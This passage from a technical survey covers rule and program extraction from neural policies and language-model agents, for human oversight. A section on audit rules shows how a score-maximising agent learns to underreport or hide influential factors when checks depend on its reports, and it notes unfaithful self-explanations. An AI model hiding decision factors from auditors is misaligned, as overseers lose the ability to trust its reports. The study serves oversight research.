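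Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). DAgger lets the learner act, records the situations that result, and gets the expert's choice of action for each. It adds these choices to the training data, refits the learner, and repeats. At the refund shop, the tree would handle some simulated customers, and the agent would supply the right next step for every conversation in which the tree had skipped the check. The tree learns to recover from its own mistakes. The method requires an environment where mistakes do no harm and an expert that can respond to situations it would not have reached by itself.

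Later work qualified the benefit. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) notes that many experiments have found DAgger better than simple imitation, but suggests that run length may not be the reason. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), errors grow at most quadratically when the choices are discrete, such as tool calls, but can grow exponentially in continuous control, such as moving a robot arm. A simpler argument for collecting states from a small tree's own runs is that the tree can't copy a large network everywhere, so it should at least copy the network in the situations the tree will meet.

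### VIPER: weighting the steps that matter

Some steps matter much more than others. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) illustrates this with an agent that starts in the middle of a corridor. To collect the full reward, it has to walk left and step down just before the end. It can collect a slightly smaller reward at the right-hand end. If each end is about ten steps away, a policy that always goes left matches the expert on nine of its ten steps but gets nothing because it never steps down, while a policy that always goes right matches the expert on one step in ten and gets almost the full reward.

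Their algorithm, VIPER, extracts a decision tree from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards which actions to take. It adds a weighting to DAgger. For a state *s* and an action *a*, let Q(*s*, *a*) be the total future reward if the agent takes *a* now and follows the network's policy afterwards, and let V(*s*) be the total if it follows the policy from the start. The weight of a state is

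w(*s*) = V(*s*) − min Q(*s*, *a*),

where the minimum is over all actions. The weight is the loss from taking the worst possible action, so it is large where a mistake would end the game and close to zero where all actions are about equally good. In each round, VIPER does the following:

1. It plays several games with the current tree (in the first round, with the network) and records every state.
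2. It adds these states to its data, labelled with the actions the network would take.
3. It draws a new sample from all the data, in which states appear in proportion to their weights.
4. It fits a decision tree to this sample with a standard algorithm.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best. On a version of the video game Pong, a VIPER tree with 769 nodes scored a perfect 21, while DAgger, which lacks the weighting, needed 7,967 nodes. To score 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. The network played from screen images, but the tree received a short list of numbers such as the ball's position and speed, so somebody had already done part of the work of making the policy readable.

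Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can prove things about them. In a simpler Pong, where the ball bounces off a wall instead of an opponent, a 31-node tree got a perfect score in 50 games. A proof tool then searched for starting positions from which the tree would lose, and found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers added one node to the tree, and the tool proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses if the ball has at least a minimum speed.

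The original network did not have this flaw, so an overseer who read the tree to learn about the network would have been misled. According to a footnote, nobody could know whether the network had other flaws. The proof also covers only the tree, so it is useful to someone who runs the tree in place of the network.

VIPER's weighting is also meant to make the tree perform well, not to make it describe the network accurately. If the refund agent's training had never penalised it for refusing customers who mention a lawyer, its value estimates for approving and refusing them might be similar, and VIPER would then give those cases little weight.

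*MoËT* (2019) extends VIPER by using mixtures of trees, and reports reward and fidelity separately. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents in the same environment. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance between size and performance.

### The price of exact rules

TREPAN and VIPER produce approximations, but the decompositional method of Lal and Mithal produces rules that give the same answer as the network on every possible input. It applies the reasoning of the tomato example to every unit, layer by layer. The inputs must be categories, so numbers such as age first have to be put into bins.

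The lists can be very long. Lal and Mithal used networks with only nine hidden units. One network predicts from census data whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, and its exact list has 12,802 rules for the answer "yes", about seven times the number of distinct "yes" cases in the training data. Few people could take in such a list, so Lal and Mithal also tried keeping only the rules that applied to at least one training case. They compared these shortened lists with trees from a simple version of TREPAN that doesn't generate new cases.

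| Task | Exact list | Shortened list | Fidelity of shortened list: all test cases | Network's errors | Fidelity of TREPAN: all test cases | Network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12,802 rules | 553 rules | 99.2% | 98.2% | 94.9% | 85.5% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% | 93.6% | 90.4% |
| Nursery admission | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% | 98.4% | 87.5% |
| Car ratings | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% | 95.1% | 38.5% |

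On the income task, the shortened list lost very little. For the car ratings, TREPAN's tree agreed with the network on 95.1% of all test cases, but on only 38.5% of those that the network got wrong. These percentages are rough, since they are consistent with a test set on which the network made only 13 errors, but the pattern has a general explanation. When two systems disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is right, so a surrogate that has learned the task well will often be correct where the network is wrong. An overseer who wants to know why the network fails needs the surrogate to match it on these cases.

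In *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020) also convert a network into a tree that reproduces it exactly, but without using bins. Each test in the tree compares a weighted sum of several inputs with a limit, so a reader has to make sense of several quantities at once. A second algorithm in the same paper produces much more compact trees that are somewhat less faithful to the network.

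### How hard extraction is in principle

A shorter route would be to guess a small set of rules and check whether the network obeys them. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) proves that checking even a single rule is co-NP-complete for networks with the most common type of unit, and also for networks that use only zeros and ones. One failing input refutes a rule and is easy to verify, but no known method can quickly rule out such inputs for every network.

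*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a recurrent network that assigns probabilities to strings is equivalent to a given automaton. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) derives this from the halting problem, which is undecidable because no program can tell of every other program whether it will ever stop. Nor can any algorithm calculate a distance between such a network and an automaton in general, because a distance of zero would mean that they are equivalent.

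Such proofs usually rely on numbers of unlimited precision, which no real computer has. With fixed precision the question can become decidable, but answering it may still take too much computation to be practical. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) analyses fixed-precision transformers, the type of network behind current language models. For some languages, the smallest automaton equivalent to a transformer is doubly exponentially larger than the transformer. In doubly exponential growth such as 2^(2^n), raising n from 5 to 6 takes the value from about four billion to about 18 billion billion. Checking whether two transformers are equivalent is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with their size.

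These results describe worst cases, and a particular network may be much simpler. Weiss and colleagues, for example, recovered several small languages in under two seconds each. But the worst-case results rule out a general tool that turns any network into a short and exact set of rules, however fast computers become. The remaining options are approximate rules, exact rules for small networks or narrow questions, and VIPER's approach of proving properties of the rules and then running the rules in place of the network.

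### Running the rules to test the policy

Recent work on trained policies tests extracted rules by applying them in the environment. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel et al., 2025) uses them to find weaknesses in agents that play Pac-Man or drive simulated cars. Its method, LEGIBLE, extracts positive rules about actions the agent takes and negative rules about actions it avoids. It discards any rule that is less than 90% accurate or applies to less than 1% of cases, and it doesn't try to describe the whole policy.

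One negative rule from Pac-Man is that the agent doesn't go north if there is a wall to the north and no food there. A person adds the knowledge that the game works the same way in every direction, and the program turns the rule into four, one for each direction. While the agent plays, the program blocks any action these rules forbid. A higher score means the agent had learned a sensible rule for some situations without applying it to similar ones, and in this example the score rose. Widening rules this way could easily make them overgeneral, but the method keeps only those that improve the score.

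In the Pac-Man levels, between 8% and 16% of the rule sets revealed a weakness, compared with at most 4% of randomly generated ones. The driving results were less clear, since random rule sets revealed more weaknesses in three of the five environments. Even if the rule sets made no difference, the significance test would flag up to 5% of them by chance, so the 5% found in the basic highway environment is weak evidence.

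Combining the useful rules raised the average score in all eleven environments. In one highway environment, the score rose from 48.1 to 193.8, while training the agent for twice as long only raised it to 74.3. At a simulated intersection, it rose only from 11.5 to 12.7. An overseer could use such a result as a list of situations where the agent fails to apply what it has learned elsewhere.

*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to explanations written in ordinary language. A user asks, for example, when the agent will tilt an antenna upwards. A language model translates the question into a database query, and a program groups the matching records and lists the conditions they share, such as low interference and a weak signal. The program then inserts these conditions into a fixed sentence template.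 The researchers also tried three language models for this last step, but the models left out some information and made mistakes.

The program then turns the explanations back into rules. If a condition appears under several actions, the rules give the action that the agent took most often in that condition. If no condition fits, they use the nearest one. This makes it possible to measure how often the rules match the agent's recorded actions, and to use the rules in place of the agent.

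In a task where the agent has to balance a pole on a cart, rules that distinguished only "low" from "high" matched the agent on 73% of steps. When the rules controlled the cart, the pole stayed up for only 17% of the best time in that environment. A user who had read the explanation would have had little reason to expect such a poor result. Rules with five levels did better in a task where a car has to climb out of a valley, matching the agent on 92% of steps and completing the task in some runs.

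On the antenna task, which came from the telecommunications company Ericsson, the original network scored 11.08. The rules that matched its actions most often, on 80% of steps, scored 10.10, while a simpler set that matched on only 70% scored 10.88. The simpler rules would therefore be a better replacement for the network, even though they describe it less accurately.

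## Extracting rules from language-model agents

The text that a language-model agent reads has no ready-made list of features like the colour and size of a tomato. Before an analyst can write "IF the customer mentions a lawyer THEN refuse", somebody has to think of mentioning a lawyer as a possible condition and then decide whether each message meets it. "My lawyer will be in touch" clearly does, but "I know my rights" is harder to classify.

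*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) calls the distance between raw traces and usable categories the vocabulary gap. Analysts often have a second language model invent the rule conditions and apply them, because few want to read 10,000 messages themselves.

### How a vocabulary can hide an error

The second model may never propose the condition that matters. If "mentions a lawyer" is missing from the vocabulary, no algorithm can put it into a rule, yet fidelity in the constructed refund shop example would still be 99.5%.

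A vaguer condition could be more misleading. Suppose the second model proposes "the customer is confrontational" and applies it to exactly the fifty eligible customers who mention a lawyer. The rule "approve eligible customers unless they are confrontational" then has a fidelity of 100%. A manager who reads it will conclude that the agent refuses customers for being rude, although the agent approves rude customers who don't mention lawyers and refuses polite ones who do.

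In the extreme case, the label only restates the decision. If the labelling model has learned similar habits from similar training data, a condition such as "the request looks unsuitable for a refund" could match the agent's decisions perfectly, but the reader would learn nothing about either model.

Such a fidelity score measures the rule and the labelling model together. If the shop switches to a newer labelling model, the score may change even though the rule and the agent are the same. The analyst can at least have people label a sample of messages and compare their labels with the model's. It also helps to edit the messages, for example by making a polite one rude without adding any mention of a lawyer, and run the agent again.

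### Rules over concepts

Gajcin and colleagues extract rules from Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, two models that judge whether a text is harmful. These judges give one verdict per text and use no tools, so they are simpler than most agents, but they do read free text. The researchers first explain individual verdicts:

1. A separate language model argues for each possible verdict and condenses its arguments into short concepts.
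2. LIME, a standard explanation tool, estimates which words in the text had the most influence on the judge.
3. A language model checks each concept against those words and drops any concept they don't support.

One judge wrongly flagged the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" The resulting explanation is that the text is harmful because of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite the "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry".

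A second algorithm, GloVE, condenses many such explanations into a list of rules. It groups similar concepts and has a language model suggest common labels for each group. A separate program estimates the probability that each concept implies each label, and GloVE picks the label that covers the most concepts. After several rounds, it writes rules of the form "harmful if this, despite that". A rule applies to a new text only if the text contains the main concept and at least one of the "despite" concepts. Readers could easily mistake the "despite" part for a comment.

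The table compares GloVE with GELPE, an older method that fits a decision tree to important words. The F1 score in the last two columns is high only if the rules find most of the texts that the judge labels harmful and flag few others.

| Dataset | Granite Guardian, fidelity: GloVE | GELPE | LlamaGuard, fidelity: GloVE | GELPE | LlamaGuard, F1: GloVE | GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88% | 61% | 93% | 97% | 0.96 | 0.98 |
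| BeaverTails | 71% | 71% | 73% | 73% | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| HarmBench | 98% | 34% | 97% | 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 83% | 71% | 57% | 68% | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| SafeRLHF | 84% | 56% | 70% | 61% | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95% | 22% | 97% | 99% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 74% | 52% | 60% | 63% | 0.66 | 0.08 |

For Granite Guardian, GloVE did better than GELPE on six of the seven datasets and equally well on the other. For LlamaGuard, GELPE had higher fidelity on five of the seven. Some of the highest scores mean little because they come from SimpleSafetyTests, which contains only harmful prompts, so a rule that flags everything would do about as well. On XSTest, GELPE's fidelity was 63%, but its rules and the judge hardly ever agreed that a text was harmful. GloVE avoids this failure, but its scores of 57% and 60% are poor for a yes-or-no verdict.

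Fidelity can be misleading here. In an ablation experiment, removing the program that checks the labels raised fidelity to LlamaGuard on OpenAIMod from 56% to 73%, but the F1 score fell to zero, so the rules no longer reproduced any "harmful" verdicts.

Gajcin and colleagues also tested whether the judges and the rules still gave correct verdicts after small changes to the texts. Adding unrelated content around the OpenAIMod texts lowered Granite Guardian's accuracy by 29 percentage points but raised the accuracy of the rules by 4. The researchers count this as robustness, which it would be if the rules replaced the judge. But the rules don't reflect a serious weakness in the judge, so an overseer who relied on them to understand it would not expect unrelated content to affect its accuracy.

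In a small user study, 18 IBM employees saw rules from one of the two methods and predicted a judge's verdicts on ten XSTest prompts. They were right 60% of the time with GloVE and 58% with GELPE, and the difference was not significant. No group worked without rules, so the study can't show that either method helped participants predict the verdicts. Participants rated GloVE's rules as more useful but, according to the paper, struggled to understand them.

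### Rules tied to activations

An analyst with access to the weights can test whether a rule corresponds to anything inside the model. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) does this with a method called MECHARULE, which looks for single activations (numbers the network computes while producing its output) that can change the model's behaviour, and then for rules that predict when they do. One of the paper's two main tasks was arithmetic with numbers up to 299.

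1. A language model examines batches of right and wrong answers and proposes conditions, such as "the first number is divisible by 3". A rule learner combines these into rules that predict when the target model answers correctly.
2. The rules divide the test problems into two groups, and a fast approximate method selects candidate activations. In the arithmetic runs with one small model, 43,008 remained.
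3. The program replaces a whole group of activations with their average values while the model writes its answer, and counts how many answers change. If even a cautious upper estimate is below 20%, it discards the group. Otherwise it splits the group in half and tests each half.
4. For every single activation that survives, the rule learner looks for a rule that predicts which answers change when the program replaces it.

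Replacing activations in groups, then searching only within the groups that have an effect, can take far fewer tests than replacing each one separately. Laboratories do the same when they pool blood samples and retest only the positive pools. Finding one influential activation among 1,024 takes 21 tests in the ideal case, instead of 1,024. But the effects of activations don't simply add up, so replacing a whole group may hide the effect that one member would have alone.

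To measure how much the search misses, Sovrano and colleagues tested every candidate separately in ten comparisons. The group search used 2.14% as many tests and found 129 of the 133 activations that changed at least half of the answers. Of all 1,198 activations above the 20% threshold, it found 66.0%. It did worst at finding activations whose replacement corrects a mistake, with only 11 of 168 found in Qwen2-7B's arithmetic.

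The activations it did find had large effects. For every problem that Qwen2-7B had solved, replacing at least one of 135 activations made the answer wrong. For 72.8% of the problems the model had got wrong, replacing at least one made the answer right, though different problems may need different replacements.

Across three models and two tasks, the search located 1,749 activations, but the rule learner found rules that predicted their effects well on new cases for only 399 of them. "Well" here means a correlation of at least 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other activations may depend on conditions that are missing from the vocabulary, or they may not follow any pattern that a short rule can express.

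The researchers also tested whether the rules from the first step helped. With those rules, they ended up with 399 good rules. When they used no first-step rules and instead grouped the problems by the model's internal states, they got 342. When they made the first-step rules meaningless by shuffling the outcomes before learning them, they got 124. The first-step rules were therefore only moderately better than no rules, and meaningless rules misdirected the search.

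A rule from MECHARULE predicts the effect of an intervention, not the model's decision. At the refund shop, a rule might be "replacing this activation changes the decision if the message mentions a lawyer". That would be much better evidence that the model reacts to lawyers than a record of a rule's predictions matching the model's decisions. But the replacement values are artificial, and the method shows only that an activation was needed for the decision, not that it was enough to produce it. The largest model in the study had about seven billion parameters.

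### Automata from traces

ATLAS needs only traces. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues applied it to an agent that tests the security of virtual machines, using 20 runs of up to 20 steps on each of 12 machines. A language model proposes categories for the agent's actions and their results, merges categories that mean the same thing, and labels every step of every run. The refund desk's trace might become "look up order, found" followed by "check eligibility, passed".

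An algorithm called Alergia then arranges the labelled runs in a tree that branches wherever two runs differ. It merges two points in the tree if similar steps follow both with similar frequencies. Suppose the refund agent sometimes looks up the customer first and sometimes the order, but then continues in the same way. Alergia would merge the points after these two lookups into one state. It would keep the points after a passed and a failed eligibility check separate, because different steps follow them. The result is an automaton with a probability on each move between states.

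In such an automaton, behavior that depends on something the categories leave out looks random. If an incoming message is labeled only "refund request", the refund agent appears to refuse 0.5% of eligible customers at random, when in fact it refuses everyone who mentions a lawyer. Twenty random requests from eligible customers would include such a person only about one time in ten, so the refusals would probably not appear. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues describe a similar limit. In one of their tasks, the agent already had what it needed but took unnecessary steps in 70% of cases. The automaton shows how often this happened, but the researchers say they don't know exactly why.

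Making the automaton readable removes more detail. For one task, the researchers kept only the shortest paths to success, which reduced the automaton from 57 states to 7. For another, they dropped the less likely moves and merged states that form loops, which reduced it from 41 states to 7. The second reduction merged a step that was important for success into a state that mostly contained exploration. Someone who reads only the reduced automaton could mistake that step for aimless searching.

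The paper gives no fidelity score, and its authors still plan to study whether users understand the automata. Its evidence is indirect. A small model, Ministral 14B, completed 1 of 60 attempts on its own and 23 of 60 when a program used the automaton to suggest one step at a time. Ministral 8B went from 3 to 17. The program also steered the models away from repetition and dead ends, which may explain some of the gain. When Ministral 8B instead received the most common successful path all at once, it completed only 1 attempt. These results suggest that the automata contain useful advice, but they may still describe the original agent poorly.

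### Programs that reproduce behaviour

A program can calculate its own conditions from what the agent observed, so the analyst doesn't have to fix the categories in advance. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents ROTE, a method that uses a language model to write many short Python programs that might explain an agent's actions so far. ROTE weights each program by how well it fits those actions. It assumes that the agent does what the correct program predicts with probability 1 − ε, and divides ε equally among the other actions. With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, a correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 0.9/0.02 = 45 relative to a program that predicted wrongly. After a few steps, a handful of programs usually hold most of the weight, and ROTE predicts the next action by a weighted vote.

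In a simple grid world where the agents ran handwritten programs, ROTE predicted actions better than the competing methods and about as well as human observers. In a simulated household, it predicted which of 19 tools a language-model agent would use next, again more accurately than every competitor, including a language model that predicted the tool directly. This is a stricter test than fitting old records, because ROTE was not given the action it had to predict. But the researchers tested only one action per run in the household. The prediction also came from a mixture of programs, so no single readable program accounts for it.

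Two variations bear on the vocabulary problem. In the household, predictions got worse when a language model first summarised the observations in ordinary language, probably because the summary dropped details that the programs needed. They also got worse when Jha and colleagues required the programs to be written as automata. That requirement did not make predictions worse in the grid world, where the agents were simple automata.

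*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) uses programs to explain the mistakes that people and models make on puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in a pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The method starts with a wrong answer and a program that solves the puzzle correctly. A language model proposes changes to a few lines of the program, and a computer runs every changed version and keeps those that produce the same wrong answer, allowing a difference of up to two cells in larger grids.

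This worked for 49.1% of the human errors examined. For the two language models in the study, it worked for between 51.5% and 62.8% of errors, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. Judging by the programs, people and models tend to oversimplify. For GPT-OSS-120B at its lowest reasoning effort, programs that reproduced errors were 29.3% shorter than comparable programs that gave the right answer. At the highest effort, they were 18.6% shorter.

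These percentages are not fidelity scores, because the language model sees the wrong answer before it proposes a program, and the program has to reproduce only that answer. Often more than one program can, and the median is two for each human error. To test whether the method finds the right one, LeGris and colleagues planted 148 errors whose programs they knew. The method found a program that reproduced the wrong answer for 99.3% of them, but named the right kind of error for only 76.4%. Some of the misclassifications came from the language model that classified the errors, which was right 85.1% of the time even when it saw the true program. Most of the rest occurred because the search found a different program with the same output. The model that proposes programs and the one that classifies them also belong to the same family, so they may be biased toward the same explanations.

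In *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, a student project at Stanford, Tey and Jiang look for one program that covers many cases. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether to buy various houses, given each one's price, floor area and distance to a school. The recovered program recommends a house if it costs less than 150,000, has more than 1,000 square feet and is more than 0.2 from the school (the unit isn't stated). It matched Gemini on 87% of new cases. The project doesn't report how often Gemini recommended buying, so a program that rejects every house might have done nearly as well. When Gemini was asked to pick its favourite of two numbers, the program "always choose the second" matched it 72% of the time.

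The students trained their system on small programs with known answers. A model that received examples reproduced an average of 91% of the outputs of 11 test programs. The figure was 61% when a model had to choose its own test inputs. The two experiments used different models, so the difference isn't due only to the choice of inputs. Exact limits were particularly hard to recover. For a program that turns scores into grades, the system tended to find the right structure but might put the boundary between A and B at 90 instead of 93. A refund rule with the wrong limit would give the right result for most customers but the wrong one for those near the limit.

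### Rules that a model states about itself

Asking the agent for its rule would be much easier. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) did this with GPT-4, which is now far out of date. They showed GPT-4 objects of different sizes, colours and shapes, labelled according to a hidden rule, and asked it to state the rule and label new objects. They then turned its stated rules into Python code, checked the translations by hand, and compared the code's labels with GPT-4's own.

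The rules GPT-4 stated described its own labels well, even though they often differed from the hidden rules it was trying to find. When the hidden rule needed only "and", "or" and "not", the stated rule agreed with 96.3% of GPT-4's labels. For a sample of harder rules, which compared objects with one another, it agreed with 95.5%. But by the end of the task, GPT-4 had found a rule equivalent to the hidden one in only 44.1% of the easier cases and in none of the harder ones. When the hidden rule was "same color as another object", for instance, GPT-4 stated a long list of sizes, shapes and colours that fitted 39% of the labels it had seen.

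The order of the task weakens this result. GPT-4 wrote down its rule before labelling the objects in the same answer, so it may have just followed what it had written. Asking for a rule also seems to have changed its behaviour. Late in the task, its accuracy with the request was lower than without it, falling from 98.7% to 93.4% on the easier rules and from 73.7% to 68.7% on the harder ones. A stricter test would compare the stated rule with labels the model had given in a separate conversation, before anyone asked for its reasons.

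Loo and colleagues cite experiments by Miles Turpin and others in which models gave plausible reasons for whichever answer they had been instructed to choose. *A positive case for faithfulness*, a 2026 paper by Harry Mayne and colleagues, concludes that models' self-explanations help to predict their behaviour. The two findings are compatible, because an explanation can improve predictions on average and still omit the factor that decided a particular case.

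### Stated factors under audit

An overseer can check stated reasons by changing the input, but rarely has the time or money to check them all. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, study how the choice of checks affects what a model reports. The model answers a question and gives each part of the input an importance between 0 and 1. An auditor replaces some of these parts and measures how often the answer changes. If p is the reported importance, Δ is the true rate of change and n is the number of replacements, the expected penalty for a factor that the auditor checks is

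(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n.

The second term comes from random error in the measurement, so it penalizes even a truthful model. Suppose that replacing the mention of a lawyer changes the refund agent's decision half the time, and the auditor tries three replacements. If the auditor checks an honest report of 0.5, the average penalty is 0.083. If the auditor checks only factors that the agent reports as important, a report of 0 is never checked and receives no penalty. If the auditor might check any factor, a report of 0 receives an average penalty of 0.333 when checked, so the honest report is the better choice.

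A simulated agent that always maximised its score behaved as this calculation suggests. When the chance of a check rose with the reported importance, it reported 36.9% of factors as having no influence although they had some. It reported every factor truthfully when the checks didn't depend on the report. Reserving a tenth of the checks for factors chosen regardless of the report made about 98% of its reports truthful. Giving the agent a bonus for every reported factor led it to exaggerate factors that had no influence.

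Real models reacted much less. Zhang and colleagues tested five models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. When the prompt listed the expected payoff of each possible report, the models almost always chose the one with the highest payoff, honest or not. When it only described the audit rule, they adapted far less. So these models don't seem to work out that hiding a factor would raise their payoff. The danger is greater if developers train a model on such a score, since training could teach it to hide factors even if it never reasons about the audit.

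The same paper reports less favourable results on tasks that don't involve strategy. It rates models' reports from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the reported importances match the measured ones exactly. The average was 0.965 for mathematical word problems, 0.783 for questions about several paragraphs, 0.709 for questions about social bias and 0.458 for questions that require unstated reasoning steps. A report that gives every factor an importance of 0.5 always scores at least 0.75, so on the last two tasks the models' reports scored lower on average than a report that contains no information. The checking method may partly explain the low scores, because it changes only one factor at a time. If two facts each support the answer, removing either one may change nothing, even if the model used both.

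### Can stated reasons replace the record?

A language model's stated reasons can't be used the way Soar's record is, because they are only another output of the same unreadable network, while Soar's record comes from the reasoning itself. If an explanation-based learner treated stated reasons as premises, it could prove a general rule from a false premise, and the proof would make the rule look better supported than it is.

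Stated reasons are more useful as suggestions for what to test. If the refund agent gives a legal threat as its reason for refusing a customer, the analyst can remove the sentence about the lawyer from the message and run the agent again. If the refusals stop, the analyst has found a condition that a sample of a few hundred records might easily have missed. If the agent instead cites the shop's terms, its answer doesn't suggest testing the legal threat. The analyst should therefore also test features of the message that the agent's stated reasons don't mention. But these tests also need a list of features, and someone has to think of including legal threats.

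## Replacing model calls with compiled rules

If the refund shop runs its four-line program instead of the agent, the program has to make the right decisions, whether or not they match the agent's. The shop also needs a way to detect requests the program doesn't cover, such as one from a customer who wants half the money back because one of two cups arrived broken.

The shop can check its program against written terms. A trace compiler has no such terms and works from the agent's past runs. *AUTO* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) presents its compiler as a modern version of Soar's chunking. However, Soar can look up which facts a decision used, while a trace compiler has to infer them from the tool calls and their results.

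### From traces to a program

The compiler that El Yadouni and Li describe is itself a language model that follows a long set of written instructions. At the refund shop, it would work roughly like this:

1. It groups runs that have the same goal by comparing the requests and the tool calls.
2. It removes calls that contributed nothing, such as lookups in a tool's documentation. Repeated calls need more care. If the agent tried three spellings of a customer's name, only the successful one matters. If it looked up three different items, the program needs all three lookups. If it requested pages 1, 2 and 3 of a list, the program needs a loop. The compiler tells these cases apart by comparing the arguments of the calls.
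3. It works out which calls depend on which. The order in the trace isn't enough, because the agent may have read the policy before the order by chance. The compiler makes one call wait for another only if it uses a value that could have come from nowhere else. If the value might also have come from the customer's message, for example, the compiler marks the dependency as suspected and enforces no order.
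4. It sorts the inputs of each call by origin. The shop's account number is a constant, the order number comes from the request, the customer's ID is a copy of an earlier result, and the number of days since delivery is a calculation. Whatever is left, such as whether a message describes damage, becomes a residual decision, a step that the program still leaves to a language model.
5. It generates the program and checks its form. If the traces don't fully determine an action that nobody can undo, it produces no program.

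Other compilers add a replay before they accept a program. They run it on the recorded inputs and compare the results with the record.

El Yadouni and Li tested step 3 on 15,775 known dependencies from artificial travel dialogues, using a simplified version of the rule that needs no language model. It found 94.3% of the dependencies, and 92.8% of those it reported were real. When they instead assumed that each call depends on the one before it, 58.4% of the reported dependencies were real. However, the simplified rule succeeded mostly by choosing the most recent call that could have supplied the value. When the researchers chose at random among the same candidates, the share that were real fell to 40.3%. The test therefore provides little evidence on whether ruling out every other source works.

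### One task compiled and one refused

El Yadouni and Li compiled a task from the AppWorld benchmark in which an agent requests money from someone through the payment app Venmo. Across three recorded runs, the agent made 34 calls, about half of them to read documentation. The compiled workflow needs 11 for the same three requests if the user is already logged in. In two runs the agent found the recipient in the app's list of friends, and in the third it searched the phone's contacts. The recorded runs don't show what determines this choice, so the compiler left it as a residual decision.

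To test the workflow, the researchers held out each of the three runs in turn and allowed only the ways of finding a recipient that appeared in the other two. The workflow passed all seven of the benchmark's tests on two of the runs. In the third, the recipient was only in the phone's contacts, which neither of the other runs had searched, so the workflow stopped without requesting any money and passed one test. It passed 15 of 21 tests overall, but these came from only three runs of one task. The researchers also translated the workflow into calls by hand and replaced the residual decision with rules they had written for this task, so the score reflects some human work as well as the recovered structure.

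The researchers originally claimed that the workflow needed both ways of finding a recipient. When they ran each one separately, searching the phone's contacts was enough in all three cases. Traces record only the path an agent took, so they can't show whether another path would have worked.

In the second task, an agent used a to-do list to change a Spotify playlist. In all three runs, it read the documentation for both adding and removing songs, and the exported log merged the two operations under one name. The compiler couldn't determine whether to add or remove the songs, so it refused to produce a program. Refusing was right given this log, though a better log might have shown which operation was needed.

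El Yadouni and Li compiled only these two of the 56 recurring scenarios in their data, so nobody knows how often the compiler would refuse or be wrong on other tasks. In the median scenario, 51.4% of the calls were documentation lookups or exact repeats, so there is a lot to remove.

### Why identical repetition is not enough

Jaber and Jaber's system, AUTO, comes from the company RightNow AI. Before compiling anything, they measured how often an agent gives the same output for the same input. They recorded the output for every input at least twice and counted a step as deterministic if the outputs matched exactly. They found that 87.1% of the 560 steps were deterministic.

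| Type of step | Identical on repetition |
|---|---|
| Sorting support tickets, extracting fields, applying a routing policy | 100% |
| Classifying a message, calling a tool | 100% |
| Assigning a priority | 92.5% |
| Summarising a message | 17.5% |

The overall figure depends heavily on the mix of step types. Only 80 of the 560 steps were summaries, and if half the steps had been, the figure would have been about 58%. The researchers also designed the tasks themselves, so the result may not carry over to a company's real traffic.

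Repetition shows that the model is consistent on the recorded inputs, but not what its output depends on. A table listing each recorded message with its decision would match any consistent agent exactly on those messages, but it couldn't handle a new one.

Even a perfectly consistent step may be hard to compile. AUTO could not compile the field-extraction step because the outputs were structured records, which AUTO's simple program language and decision trees couldn't produce. A language model then proposed a program that always returned the same output, and AUTO rejected it after finding an input where that output was wrong. On the routing task, the compiled program matched the agent on all 40 examples. In a run with a quarter of the examples held out, it matched on 36, the minimum needed to pass.

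### Guards and fallback

A guard is a test that decides whether the compiled rules or the model will handle an input. AUTO's guard compares a new request with the recorded ones by the three-letter sequences they share. If even the closest recorded request is too different, the model answers, and AUTO records the answer for the next version of the program.

AUTO uses conformal calibration to set how far a request may differ from the recorded ones before the guard hands it back. It measures each recorded request's distance from the others and sets the limit so that a chosen share α of these distances lies above it. With α = 0.1, the guard hands back about one in ten requests that resemble the recorded ones. A higher α makes the guard stricter. The calibration thus controls how often the guard hands back familiar requests unnecessarily. It gives no guarantee about how many unfamiliar requests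 get through, and those are the dangerous ones. A request of a new kind can easily share most of its letters with an old one and so fall within the limit.

Jaber and Jaber tested this on a stream of 300 support tickets in which new categories appeared at three points. They compared the compiled program's answers with the labels they had intended when designing the stream.

| Guard | Fallback | Compiled answers | Different from the intended label |
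|---|---|---|---|
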